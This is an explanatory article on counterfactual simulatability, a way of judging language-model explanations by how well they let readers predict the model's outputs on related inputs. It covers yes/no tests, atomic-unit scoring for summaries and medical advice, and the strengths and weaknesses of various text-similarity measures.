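# Counterfactual simulatability of explanations for generated text

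## What does it mean to test an explanation by predicting the model?

Counterfactual simulatability measures the quality of an explanation of a machine learning model's output by how well it lets an observer predict the model's outputs on other, related inputs. Researchers now apply it mainly to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer they give. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is informative about the model, and testing predictions is a better one because they can turn out to be wrong.

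*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual example. A model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Someone who reads this will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it does, the explanation has led the reader to a correct prediction, even though penguins cannot fly. If it answers "no", the model is right about penguins, but the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

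Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two experiments that test whether a person can use an explanation to simulate a model. In forward simulation, the person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must work out what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet measured counterfactual simulation for machine learning models. Chen and colleagues describe their own study as the first to do so for explanations in free-form language, and they set the version of the test that later work builds on. Their test uses new inputs because an explanation often contains the answer it explains ("thus, a pear would float"), so a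 reader asked to predict that same answer could just copy it.

### The yes/no test

In this literature, a *counterfactual* is a new input related to the original one, as the penguin question is to the eagle question. The *simulator* is the person or language model that makes the prediction. It sees the original question, the model's answer and the explanation, then either predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual or declines to, because many explanations are irrelevant to many questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues' instructions for language models acting as simulators, a model explains that gorillas do not fight pandas because both are herbivores and herbivores do not fight one another. This explanation implies nothing about whether herbivores fight carnivores, so the simulator should make no prediction on that question. A counterfactual is *simulatable* only if the explanation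 supports a prediction about it.

Annotators sometimes disagree about whether an explanation supports a prediction. Suppose a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this supported a prediction for "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because it reveals the method of comparing lifespans. Others declined to predict because the explanation gives no lifespan for either turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this disagreement by framing the task as logical entailment, asking whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implies an answer to the new question.

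The simulator must follow the explanation even where it is false, and use ordinary human knowledge for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model's explanation is that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can. The simulator knows that pigs are omnivores, so it should predict that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second rule has a drawback. A model that does not class pigs as omnivores could answer "no" and remain consistent with its explanation, yet the test would record a failure. They accepted this because probing the model's knowledge for every counterfactual would be slow and difficult. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to this, using an example from Chen and colleagues' own materials. A model compares a hummingbird (2 grams) with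 a pea (1 gram), and the counterfactual asks whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. A correct prediction requires knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation does not mention. The objection seems right in that some of the failures the test counts against an explanation are really disagreements about background facts.

Two numbers summarize the results. *Precision* is the share of predictions that come true:

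precision = correct predictions ÷ simulatable counterfactuals

Counterfactuals on which the simulator declined do not enter the calculation. An explanation that supports very few predictions can therefore still score well, which is one reason for the second number. *Generality* captures how diverse the simulatable counterfactuals are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable counterfactuals

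The explanation "humans do not consume meat" supports predictions for "Do Christians consume meat?", "Do Americans consume meat?" and "Do kids consume meat?" One of the similarity measures that Chen and colleagues use divides the number of content words two questions share by the number of distinct content words in both. Each pair here shares two words ("consume" and "meat") out of four, giving a similarity of 0.5. Generality is one minus the average similarity, so it is also 0.5 for these three questions. The narrower explanation "Muslims do not consume pork" would support a less varied set of questions. In the study, precision and generality were almost uncorrelated, meaning that explanations covering more varied questions were about as reliable as narrower ones.

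### What Chen and colleagues found

The study used two datasets. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Stanford Human Preference asks which of two replies to an online post is more helpful. Language models wrote ten counterfactuals for each StrategyQA explanation and six for each preference explanation. About 59% of the StrategyQA counterfactuals and 79% of the preference counterfactuals were simulatable. People made the predictions on StrategyQA, and GPT-4 made them on the preference data.

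In 2023 tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models' explanations had low precision. On StrategyQA, about one in five predictions based on them were wrong. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations.

Whether 80% is low depends on the comparison. Blind guessing between two answers would give about 50%. People were more consistent with their own explanations than GPT-4 was. When human annotators explained their own answers and then answered the counterfactuals themselves, precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. The researchers also checked that the measure could detect a bad explanation. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

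The simulators are a weaker point. Human simulators agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 on StrategyQA and only 0.27 on the preference data (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves, which justifies using it as a substitute but doesn't make the judgments more reliable. When two careful readers draw different predictions from the same explanation, the precision score depends partly on which reader made the prediction.

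### Plausibility and faithfulness

Simulatability is easily confused with two other properties of explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to conflate the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

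Simulatability differs from plausibility because an explanation can be sensible, and even true, and still mislead readers about the model. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". In principle, an absurd explanation can also help readers predict a model accurately, as the chopsticks explanation would if the model applied it to every omnivore.

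Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.012 between the precision of explanations and their plausibility ratings. Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings does not seem to explain the result. The team infers that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs people prefer, may not improve precision. This worry is reasonable, but the comparison covers only four explanations per question, all from two closely related models, and a link could still exist across a wider range of explanations.

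Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human must make the predictions from the explanation. On this view, a complete printout of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, since the weights determine every output, but useless for simulation, since nobody can read it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, set faithfulness aside and ask whether explanations help users predict a model even if they are not strictly faithful. Mayne and colleagues instead use prediction to measure faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer anticipate the model's behavior on related inputs.

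If an explanation leads careful readers to wrong predictions, that counts against its faithfulness, subject to the problem of background facts. Correct predictions are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation may describe a pattern in the model's behavior without describing what produces it. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from an unrelated model that had merely given the same answer helped prediction almost as much as the model's own. The unrelated model had no access to the first model's internal process, so most of the predictive value evidently does not require self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues read the small remaining advantage of self-explanations as a sign that the model has some.

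A model writes a *chain-of-thought explanation* before its output, so the output can depend on the explanation. It writes a *post-hoc explanation* after the output, when it can only justify the answer it has already given. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between the two, although they had expected chain-of-thought explanations to be more precise for this reason. For GPT-4, chain-of-thought explanations scored 81.1% on StrategyQA and post-hoc explanations scored 83.9%. On the preference data, the scores were 93.0% and 91.5% respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that in both cases the reasoning a model writes out may not correspond to its internal reasoning, but add that the question needs further experiments.

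### Why generated text needs a different test

The tests so far use yes/no predictions, which either match the model's answer or do not. A predicted news summary can't be checked this way, a problem Chen and colleagues recognized and left to future work. Suppose a model explains a summary by saying that named entities (people, places, organizations) are important. A simulator reads a new article and writes the summary it expects, including all the names. The model's summary also includes all the names, but the two texts will almost certainly differ. A test that required identical wording would fail this accurate explanation and nearly every other one, so it could not separate good explanations from bad.

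Even the model itself might fail a test of predicting its own output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. A perfect observer could not predict the exact wording of a summary if the model would word it differently on the next run.

To get around this, Chen and colleagues suggested showing a simulator the model's real output among several fakes and having it use the explanation to pick out the real one. This restores a single right answer, but the score depends heavily on the fakes. The explanation in the example makes the choice easy if the fakes lack named entities, but doesn't help if they include them.

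Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, instead changed what counts as a prediction. In their example, the explanation is "the summary should include the key event", and the counterfactual is an article on the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics. An observer can infer that the summary will mention the ceremony, but not its exact wording. They therefore define the observer's expectation as a set of possible outputs, in this case all summaries that mention the ceremony. A counterfactual is simulatable if that set is much smaller than the set of all possible outputs, and the prediction succeeds if the model's actual output falls inside it.

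This is a natural extension of the yes/no test, but it loses some of that test's convenient properties. A yes/no prediction always rules out one of the two answers, whereas a prediction about text can be specific or vague, and a vague one is easier to satisfy. If a reader could infer from an explanation only that the summary will be shorter than the article, the prediction would almost never be wrong, but the reader would learn almost nothing. Text also has no equivalent of the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions, so a precision of 0.8 for summaries does not mean the same as 80% on StrategyQA.

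There are too many possible summaries that mention an opening ceremony to list them all, and it isn't always clear which ones count. For example, a summary might describe athletes on boats along the Seine without using the word "ceremony". Limpijankit and colleagues therefore score an approximation. They split the explanation into pieces of information that can be checked separately, then look for those pieces in the model's new output.

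## How can a prediction about generated text be scored?

Limpijankit and colleagues split an explanation into pieces they call *atomic units*. The idea comes from research on fact-checking, where splitting a complex claim into parts makes it easier to verify. They apply it to summarizing news articles and to *medical suggestion*, a task in which a model answers a patient's question with advice.

### The procedure

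The study's prompts contain worked examples that show a model what to produce at each step. One is about a CNN article on Zully Broussard, who gave a kidney to a stranger. With the help of a new computer program, her donation led to transplants for six patients.

In the first step, the model under test writes a summary and an explanation of it. In the example, the explanation is that the summary should start with the subject's key decision or action, then cover the factors behind the event's success, and end with the major outcomes and aggregated statistics. The researchers wanted explanations that apply to many articles, so the prompt forbids any reference to the topic and warns of a heavy penalty for being too specific. The explanation therefore doesn't mention kidneys or Broussard.

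GPT-4 Turbo then writes three or five counterfactuals, depending on the experiment. The prompt gives it the explanation without the original article and asks for varied news stories whose summaries it could "confidently guess". The sample stories for the kidney explanation cover the eradication of a strain of polio, a breakthrough in nuclear fusion and the origin of radio bursts in deep space. A counterfactual in this task is therefore a new article that fits the pattern in the explanation but need not otherwise resemble the original. Medical counterfactuals stay closer to the original because they describe patients with similar symptoms.

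Next, GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into atomic units. The kidney explanation yields four:

- the main decision or action
- the factors behind the success
- the major outcomes
- aggregated statistics

An annotator, either a person or GPT-4 Turbo, looks for each unit in the counterfactual. If any unit is missing, the researchers discard that counterfactual as not simulatable.

Finally, the model under test receives the counterfactual with the same prompt as before and writes a new summary, without seeing its earlier explanation. The annotator looks for each unit in the new summary, and the share of units present is the precision score for that counterfactual. The explanation's score is the average over its simulatable counterfactuals.

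### The five equations

In the equations, O is the set of all outputs the model could produce, x′ is a counterfactual, e is the explanation, and M(x′) is the model's actual output on the counterfactual. The observer's expectation, h(x′), is the set of outputs in O that the observer considers possible after reading the explanation.

Two of the equations state what the researchers would ideally measure. The first is generality, which carries over from the yes/no test:

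(1) generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over pairs of simulatable counterfactuals

Here α is a measure of how similar two counterfactuals are. The second equation defines precision as the share of simulatable counterfactuals on which the model's output falls inside the expected set:

(2) precision = average of 1[M(x′) ∈ h(x′)] over simulatable counterfactuals

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and the symbol ∈ means "is a member of". The third equation specifies which outputs belong to h(x′) by means of atomic units, each written a:

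(3) h(x′) = {o ∈ O : every a that is in both e and x′ is also in o}

In words, the observer expects the output to include everything that the explanation mentions and the new input contains. If the explanation mentions quotes and the new article has quotes, the summary should have one too. In another example from the prompts, the explanation mentions a key event, surprising details, quotes and related earlier events, but the article is a general piece about the benefits of urban parks and contains none of them. Every possible summary then satisfies equation 3, so the explanation does not narrow what the observer expects.

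The fourth equation gives the condition for keeping a counterfactual:

(4) simulatability = 1 if every a in e is also in x′, and 0 otherwise

The last is the formula that produces the reported precision scores:

(5) precision = number of units of e found in M(x′) ÷ number of units in e

### Scoring two summaries

The sample annotations in the prompts use the original articles rather than the counterfactuals the study would use, but the calculation is the same. In the kidney example, all four units appear in the article. The annotation counts the ages of the donors and recipients, which ranged from 26 to 70, as the aggregated statistics. The summary covers Broussard's decision to donate, the new computer program and the kidney transplants for six patients.

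All four units also appear here, so precision is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The decision is the donation, the contributing factor is the computer program, and the outcome is the transplants. The only statistic is the word "six", which is also part of the outcome, so one phrase satisfies two units.

A second example is an article on the 20th season of Major League Soccer. The explanation yields three units: the milestone event and its date, the developments leading up to it, and ongoing debates or challenges. The sample summary states only that the 20th season is beginning and that the league has changed dramatically since 1996. The annotation marks the developments as present and the debates as absent. It also marks the first unit as absent, because the summary mentions the milestone but gives no date. Precision is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

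If GPT-4 Turbo had split the explanation more finely, with the milestone and its date as separate units, the same summary would contain two of the four units and score 0.5 instead. Neither split is obviously wrong, so some of the variation in scores may come from how the explanation was divided rather than from what the model did.

### Calculating generality

Limpijankit and colleagues use cosine similarity to calculate generality. A language-processing model converts each counterfactual into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

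The sample counterfactuals for the football explanation include articles on a SpaceX launch, the release of the first iPhone and the adoption of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Suppose that all three are simulatable and that their similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| SpaceX launch and iPhone release | 0.5 |
| SpaceX launch and human rights declaration | 0.3 |
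| iPhone release and human rights declaration | 0.4 |

The average is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.4, so generality is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the article on the declaration lacked one of the units, the researchers would discard it and only the first pair would remain. Generality would fall to 0.5 even though the explanation had not changed. With only one simulatable counterfactual, generality could not be calculated because there would be no pairs.

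Limpijankit and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity depends heavily on subject matter. Many of their generated news articles had the same structure, such as a headline, then the time and place, then a quote, but still received high generality scores because their topics and vocabulary differed. For explanations about how to build a summary, variety in structure, which cosine similarity largely fails to measure, is arguably as important as variety in topic.

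### Why medical advice needs two lists

In summarization, an annotator can use each unit for both checks, looking for "relevant quotes" first in the article and then in the summary, because a summary repeats parts of its source. Medical advice does not repeat the patient's question in this way. For example, a patient reports a runny nose, and the model recommends seeing a specialist.

One of the study's medical examples explains the advice given to a patient with persistent nasal discharge and frequent sneezing. According to the explanation, the patient may have chronic sinusitis because the symptoms have lasted more than three months. The recommended steps are an examination by a specialist, a bacterial culture to test for infection, and a nasal washer with saline solution. Equation 3 produces the wrong expectation here because the symptoms are the only units that appear in both the explanation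 and a similar patient's question. The observer would therefore expect the model to repeat the symptoms and would expect nothing about treatment.

Limpijankit and colleagues therefore have GPT-4 Turbo sort the units into two lists. The first contains patient information, such as symptoms, demographic details and medical history, and the second contains suggestions. Annotators look for the patient information in the new question and the suggestions in the new advice. The paper gives no separate equations for this case, but the procedure amounts to:

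simulatability = 1 if every patient detail in e is also in x′, and 0 otherwise

precision = number of suggestions in e found in M(x′) ÷ number of suggestions in e

The medical prediction is also stronger. A summary explanation supports a separate prediction for each unit, for example that the summary will have a quote if the article has one. A medical explanation supports only a single joint prediction, that a patient with all of these details will receive all of these suggestions. The researchers could not split this prediction further because the explanations often don't make clear which symptom led to which suggestion.

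An example from the paper shows both checks. The patient in the counterfactual has been congested "for the last few months", with a constant runny nose and sneezing fits. All three patient details are present, so the counterfactual is simulatable. The model's new advice is to try an antihistamine such as loratadine if the symptoms seem related to an allergy, and possibly a saline nasal spray.

| Suggestion in the explanation | Found in the new advice? |
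|---|---|
| Diagnostic methods (endoscopy, imaging) | No |
| Test for infection with a bacterial culture | No |
| Use a nasal washer with saline solution | Yes |

Precision is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The matching is loose, so in the annotation a saline spray apparently counts as a nasal washer, and "the last few months" as more than three months. In the study, human annotators were told that a point need not appear in the same words. If a unit gives a hemoglobin level of 10.5, slightly below normal, a mention of below-normal levels is enough.

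The prompts also include separate sample annotations for each medical check. In the sample for the first check, a patient has had mucus in the throat and a runny nose since catching the flu a couple of months earlier. The annotation finds three of the four listed patient details but no statement that the patient has no allergies. In the sample for the second check, a piece of advice includes every expected suggestion except the bacterial culture, three of four, and scores 0.75. The flu patient's question could not have received that score, because the researchers would have discarded it after the first check.

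One of the three details found for the flu patient is "persistent nasal discharge and frequent sneezing", although the patient never mentions sneezing. Half of the unit was enough here, but in the football example a milestone without a date counted as absent. These samples are meant to teach GPT-4 Turbo how to annotate, so it received inconsistent guidance on units that combine two pieces of information.

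Sorting units into two lists also leaves out part of the explanation. The suspected cause, chronic sinusitis, is neither something the patient reported nor something to do, so it belongs on neither list. Yet it may well be the most useful part for predicting what the model will recommend to someone else. Sometimes a cause is listed by mistake, as when GPT-4 Turbo included "possible heat-induced asthma" among a patient's symptoms. A new question would then have had to mention the model's own guess about the cause to count as simulatable.

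### Partial credit

The precision defined in equation 2 and the precision calculated with equation 5 are different quantities. Once a counterfactual has passed the input check, equation 3 requires the output to contain every unit. An output that lacks one unit falls outside the expected set, and equation 2 counts it as a failure. Equation 5 gives it partial credit:

| Example | Units found | Equation 2 | Equation 5 |
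|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney donor summary | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Football league summary | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sample medical advice | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Advice to the congested patient | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 |

Limpijankit and colleagues note that the two formulas differ. They introduce the unit-based method because nobody can list every output in the expected set, but that difficulty does not require partial credit. Once annotators have marked each unit as present or absent, the strict score is 1 if all are present and 0 if any is missing, so they could have reported both scores from the same annotations.

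The choice greatly affects what a score means. Suppose every explanation has four units and the average under equation 5 is 0.8. The strict score could be as high as 0.8, if four outputs in five contain every unit and the fifth contains none. It could be as low as 0.2, if one output in five contains every unit and the other four each lack one. A reader relying on the explanations would usually be entirely right and occasionally entirely wrong in the first case, but would usually find one unit missing in the second.

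There is still a good argument for partial credit. A reader who expects four things and finds three has learned something true about the model, and a score of zero hides that. Strict scoring also penalizes detailed explanations. If each unit has a 90% chance of appearing in the output, independently of the others, an explanation with four units succeeds completely about 66% of the time, and one with eight units about 43%. Equation 5 gives both explanations an expected score of 0.9. It seems more informative than strict scoring for comparing explanations of different lengths, but it does not measure the chance that the reader's expectation comes true, which is what equation 2 defines.

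### Unexpected content costs nothing

The name "precision" is also misleading. In information retrieval, precision is the share of a search's results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the search finds. Equation 5 divides by the number of units the explanation led the reader to expect, so it measures recall. To calculate precision in the usual sense, an annotator would split the new output into units and find the share that the explanation had led the reader to expect.

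In the congested patient's case, the model suggested an antihistamine, which nothing in the explanation had led the reader to expect, but this didn't affect the score. If the model had also recommended the diagnostic tests and the bacterial culture, the score would have been 1, the maximum, even though the reader hadn't predicted the antihistamine. Additional advice that contradicts the explanation wouldn't lower the score either. If the model recommended all three expected steps and then told the patient to start antibiotics immediately, without waiting for the culture result, the score would still be 1 because every expected unit would be present, although the additional advice defeats the purpose of the culture.

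Strict scoring would not solve this problem, because equation 3 only lists what an output must contain and excludes nothing. This simplification is reasonable for summaries, since the prompt asks the model to describe the summary's essential elements and a reader would not take the description as complete. It is harder to defend for medical advice. Someone who wants to know what a model will tell patients presumably cares a lot about whether it will recommend a drug that its explanation never mentioned.

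Treating an explanation as a list of contents also ignores other kinds of prediction. In the kidney explanation, the decision comes first, then the factors, then the outcomes. A summary that opened with the statistics and ended with the decision would break this order and still score 1. Predictions about tone, length or what the model will leave out are missed in the same way.

### All units must appear in the counterfactual

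Equation 4 is stricter than Limpijankit and colleagues' definition of a simulatable counterfactual, which only requires the explanation to narrow the observer's expectation substantially. In one of the paper's examples, an article about a government reversing its plan to end renewable energy subsidies contains three of the explanation's four units. The researchers count it as not simulatable, although a reader could still expect the summary to cover those three. An article with three of the four units therefore contributes nothing, even though a summary with three of the four earns 0.75.

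The requirement simplifies scoring by ruling out the possibility that a unit is missing from the summary because the article lacked it. But equation 3 already rules this out by covering only the units that appear in both the explanation and the new input. The researchers could have kept the subsidy article and scored its summary on three units. That would not work for medical advice, because nobody can tell which suggestions to drop when a symptom is missing.

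Medical counterfactuals are especially likely to fail the check in equation 4, because medical explanations list specific details and a new patient must report every one of them. A sample question in the instructions for writing medical counterfactuals would probably fail, since it mentions neither the frequent sneezing nor the mucus of several colors included in the example's explanation. In the study's human evaluation, only slightly more than half of the medical counterfactuals passed. The scores therefore describe how well explanations predict the model's advice to closely matching patients and provide little evidence about patients who share only some of the details.

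### A rule in place of a reader

In this procedure, the prediction is always that the new output will contain every unit on the list. Limpijankit and colleagues' annotators only check whether the units are present, whereas Chen and colleagues had annotators infer the model's answer to each new question.

Some later studies still use a predictor. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor answers each counterfactual question once without the explanation and once with it. Hong and Roth use a similar two-phase procedure with both people and language models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studies responses to open-ended prompts, a simulator model predicts whether particular claims about the response will be true.

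The rule takes little effort to apply. It also avoids some of the disagreement among annotators in the yes/no test, because deciding whether a summary contains a quote is easier than deciding what an explanation implies.

However, the rule is a good substitute only if real readers would form the same expectations. Suppose a new patient reports all the nasal symptoms and adds that the symptoms began the week the patient got a cat. A reader would probably expect advice about allergies and think a bacterial culture less likely. The expectation stays the same under the rule, because only the listed details count and all of them are present. If the model then recommended an allergy test, it would lose credit for advice that a sensible reader might have predicted.

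The rule can also be too generous. A reader who sees "aggregated statistics" in the kidney explanation and then reads the polio article might expect the summary to give the number of cases prevented. If the summary gave only the year of the last case, the reader would be wrong, but an annotator could still mark "aggregated statistics" as present. Unlike a reader who commits to a specific prediction beforehand, the annotator can search the new output for anything that fits, and a vague unit makes a fit easier to find.

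The scores are therefore best understood as measuring how consistently a model follows its own explanations. Limpijankit and colleagues similarly attribute low medical scores to the model's behavior "not adhering to its explanation". Explanations can help people predict a model only if the model follows them consistently, but measuring that consistency does not establish what people would predict.

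## What would other measures of similarity count as a match?

Comparing atomic units is one of several ways to check a prediction against the text a model then produces. The choice of measure matters most when two texts use nearly the same words but give opposite advice.

Suppose a patient has chest pain during exercise and recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement powder, a case adapted from an example in Limpijankit and colleagues' paper. An observer who has read an explanation of the model's earlier advice predicts that it will write "Stop the supplement and see a cardiologist." Here are three invented outputs to compare with that prediction:

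- a reversal: "Continue the supplement and see a cardiologist."
- a paraphrase: "Quit taking the powder and consult a heart specialist."
- an omission: "See a cardiologist."

A good measure should count the paraphrase as a match and score the omission and the reversal lower. For medical advice, the reversal should arguably score lowest, because it could lead the patient to keep taking something harmful.

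### Matching the words

*Exact match* scores two texts 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. *Token-overlap F1* gives partial credit for shared words. *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of reading-comprehension questions, uses both measures and ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* (2026) gives the full formula, which also ignores capitalization.

After these adjustments, the prediction has five words (stop, supplement, and, see, cardiologist). The reversal also has five, and four of them are the same:

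precision = shared words ÷ words in the prediction = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

recall = shared words ÷ words in the actual output = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.8

The paraphrase has seven words and shares only "and" with the prediction, so its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1/7, and its F1 is about 0.17. Token overlap therefore gives the opposite advice a much higher score than the same advice in different words. The omission has an F1 of 0.57.

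Exact match gives all three outputs 0. It rejects anything that is not identical, so rejecting the reversal does not show that it detected the change in meaning. It is strict even for short answers. When the SQuAD researchers compared one person's answers with other people's to the same questions, only 77.0% matched exactly, and the average F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match and F1 are reasonable when the answer is a short phrase from a passage, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, but not when it is a paragraph of advice.

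### Embedding similarity

Cosine similarity, which Limpijankit and colleagues use to calculate generality, can also compare a predicted text with an actual one. If the vectors for the two texts are u and v, each with n numbers:

cosine similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The vectors (*embeddings*) represent meaning as well as wording, so "cardiologist" and "heart specialist" should be close together. But opposites such as "stop" and "continue" can also be close, because they appear in similar contexts.

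Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, illustrates the problem using the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine embedding models rated the sentence's negation as closer to it than a paraphrase that people had judged almost equivalent, and the ninth rated them equally close. The models did better on average. Across all the sentence pairs that people considered very similar, they rated the paraphrase as closer in 77% of cases and the negation as at least as close in the rest.

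In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One instruction was to withhold a study drug from participants who report chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a similarity of 0.96, far above the software's cutoff of 0.60. The software approved all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed. A higher cutoff would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites received similar scores.

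This is partly because people can reverse an instruction by changing one word, but often change most of the words when they paraphrase it. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept about as many of the original words, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase closer to the original in 79% to 90% of comparisons. So embeddings contain some information about reversals, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The study is small, with one author and one annotator, though its main result agrees with Cao's. The invented reversal would probably receive a very high similarity score, possibly higher than the paraphrase's.

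### Entailment and language-model judges

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Many such models label the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the other two). A correct model would label the reversal a contradiction, the paraphrase an entailment and the omission neutral. Some systems use only "supported" and "unsupported", and would label both the reversal and the omission "unsupported".

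The direction of entailment also matters. If the test checks only whether the output entails the prediction, additional advice in the output is not penalized, as with atomic units. Also checking whether the prediction entails the output would penalize an output that adds a drug the observer had not expected.

Entailment models make mistakes. Frias tried one as a replacement for cosine similarity and measured how often it ranked a faithful rewrite above an instruction whose meaning had changed. Guessing would give 50%. The model did so in 83% of comparisons on the first set of texts but only 53% on a separately written set. Good performance on one set therefore doesn't guarantee it on another, though the second estimate is imprecise because that set had only 40 texts.

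A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model that receives two texts and a question about them, and returns a label or a score. It can recognize paraphrases and reversals, but its answer depends on the question. A judge asked whether the output "covers the supplement" could accept the reversal. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) avoids this by using separate criteria for whether a report states the same finding, states the opposite or does not mention it. The same criteria would work equally well for medical advice.

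The table below compares the measures, assuming the entailment model, the judge and the annotator of atomic units make no mistakes. The judge uses the three radiology criteria.

| Measure | Reversal | Paraphrase | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Embedding similarity | Probably very high | Probably high | Probably high |
| Entailment, three labels | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
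| Language-model judge | Supplement: opposite; cardiologist: same | Both the same | Supplement: not mentioned; cardiologist: same |
| Atomic units | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Scoring by atomic units handles the paraphrase well, but it gives the reversal and the omission the same half credit. Both lack one of the two expected suggestions, "stop the supplement", and the score does not record that the reversal recommends the opposite. Replacing "found" and "not found" with the three radiology criteria would fix this without changing the rest of the procedure.

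### The history of unit-based scoring

Researchers developed unit-based scoring because good summaries of the same material differ. In the early 2000s, the Document Understanding Conference, which evaluated summarization systems, compared each summary with a single human-written one. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, found that this method scored some human summaries as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5. They argued that two people choose different content, so comparing summaries with just one person's choices will give even good ones low scores.

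Their alternative, the *Pyramid method*, starts with several human summaries of the same documents. Annotators identify units of content, each no longer than a clause, and weight each unit by how many summaries include it. In a set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, the fact that two Libyans had been accused appeared in all four, so it had a weight of 4. The year of the indictment appeared in three, so it had a weight of 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for the same number of units. If the two heaviest units have weights of 4 and 3, a summary with two units weighing 3 and 1 scores (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 3), or about 0.57.

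Kathleen McKeown co-wrote both *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) and the study by Limpijankit and colleagues. Limpijankit and colleagues keep the method's small units but drop its weights, so every unit counts equally.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to check facts. They split biographies written by language models into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58%. They needed units smaller than ChatGPT's sentences because 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They assumed that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose this type of text because these assumptions hold fairly well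 for biographies.

Counting each suggestion as one unit works less well for medical advice, where suggestions differ in importance. "Stop the supplement" and "drink more water" are not equally important to someone with chest pain. *ASCRIBE* (2026), which evaluates clinical notes by the share of reference facts they contain, adds a second score that covers only the clinically significant facts. A similar score for explanations would show whether a model follows them on the most important suggestions.

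### Can models split medical text reliably?

Every unit-based score depends on how the text is split into units, and medical text seems harder to split than encyclopedic text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from biographies and other factual texts. One claim misrepresented the original, and 13 needed surrounding context to make sense. In the study by Limpijankit and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly.

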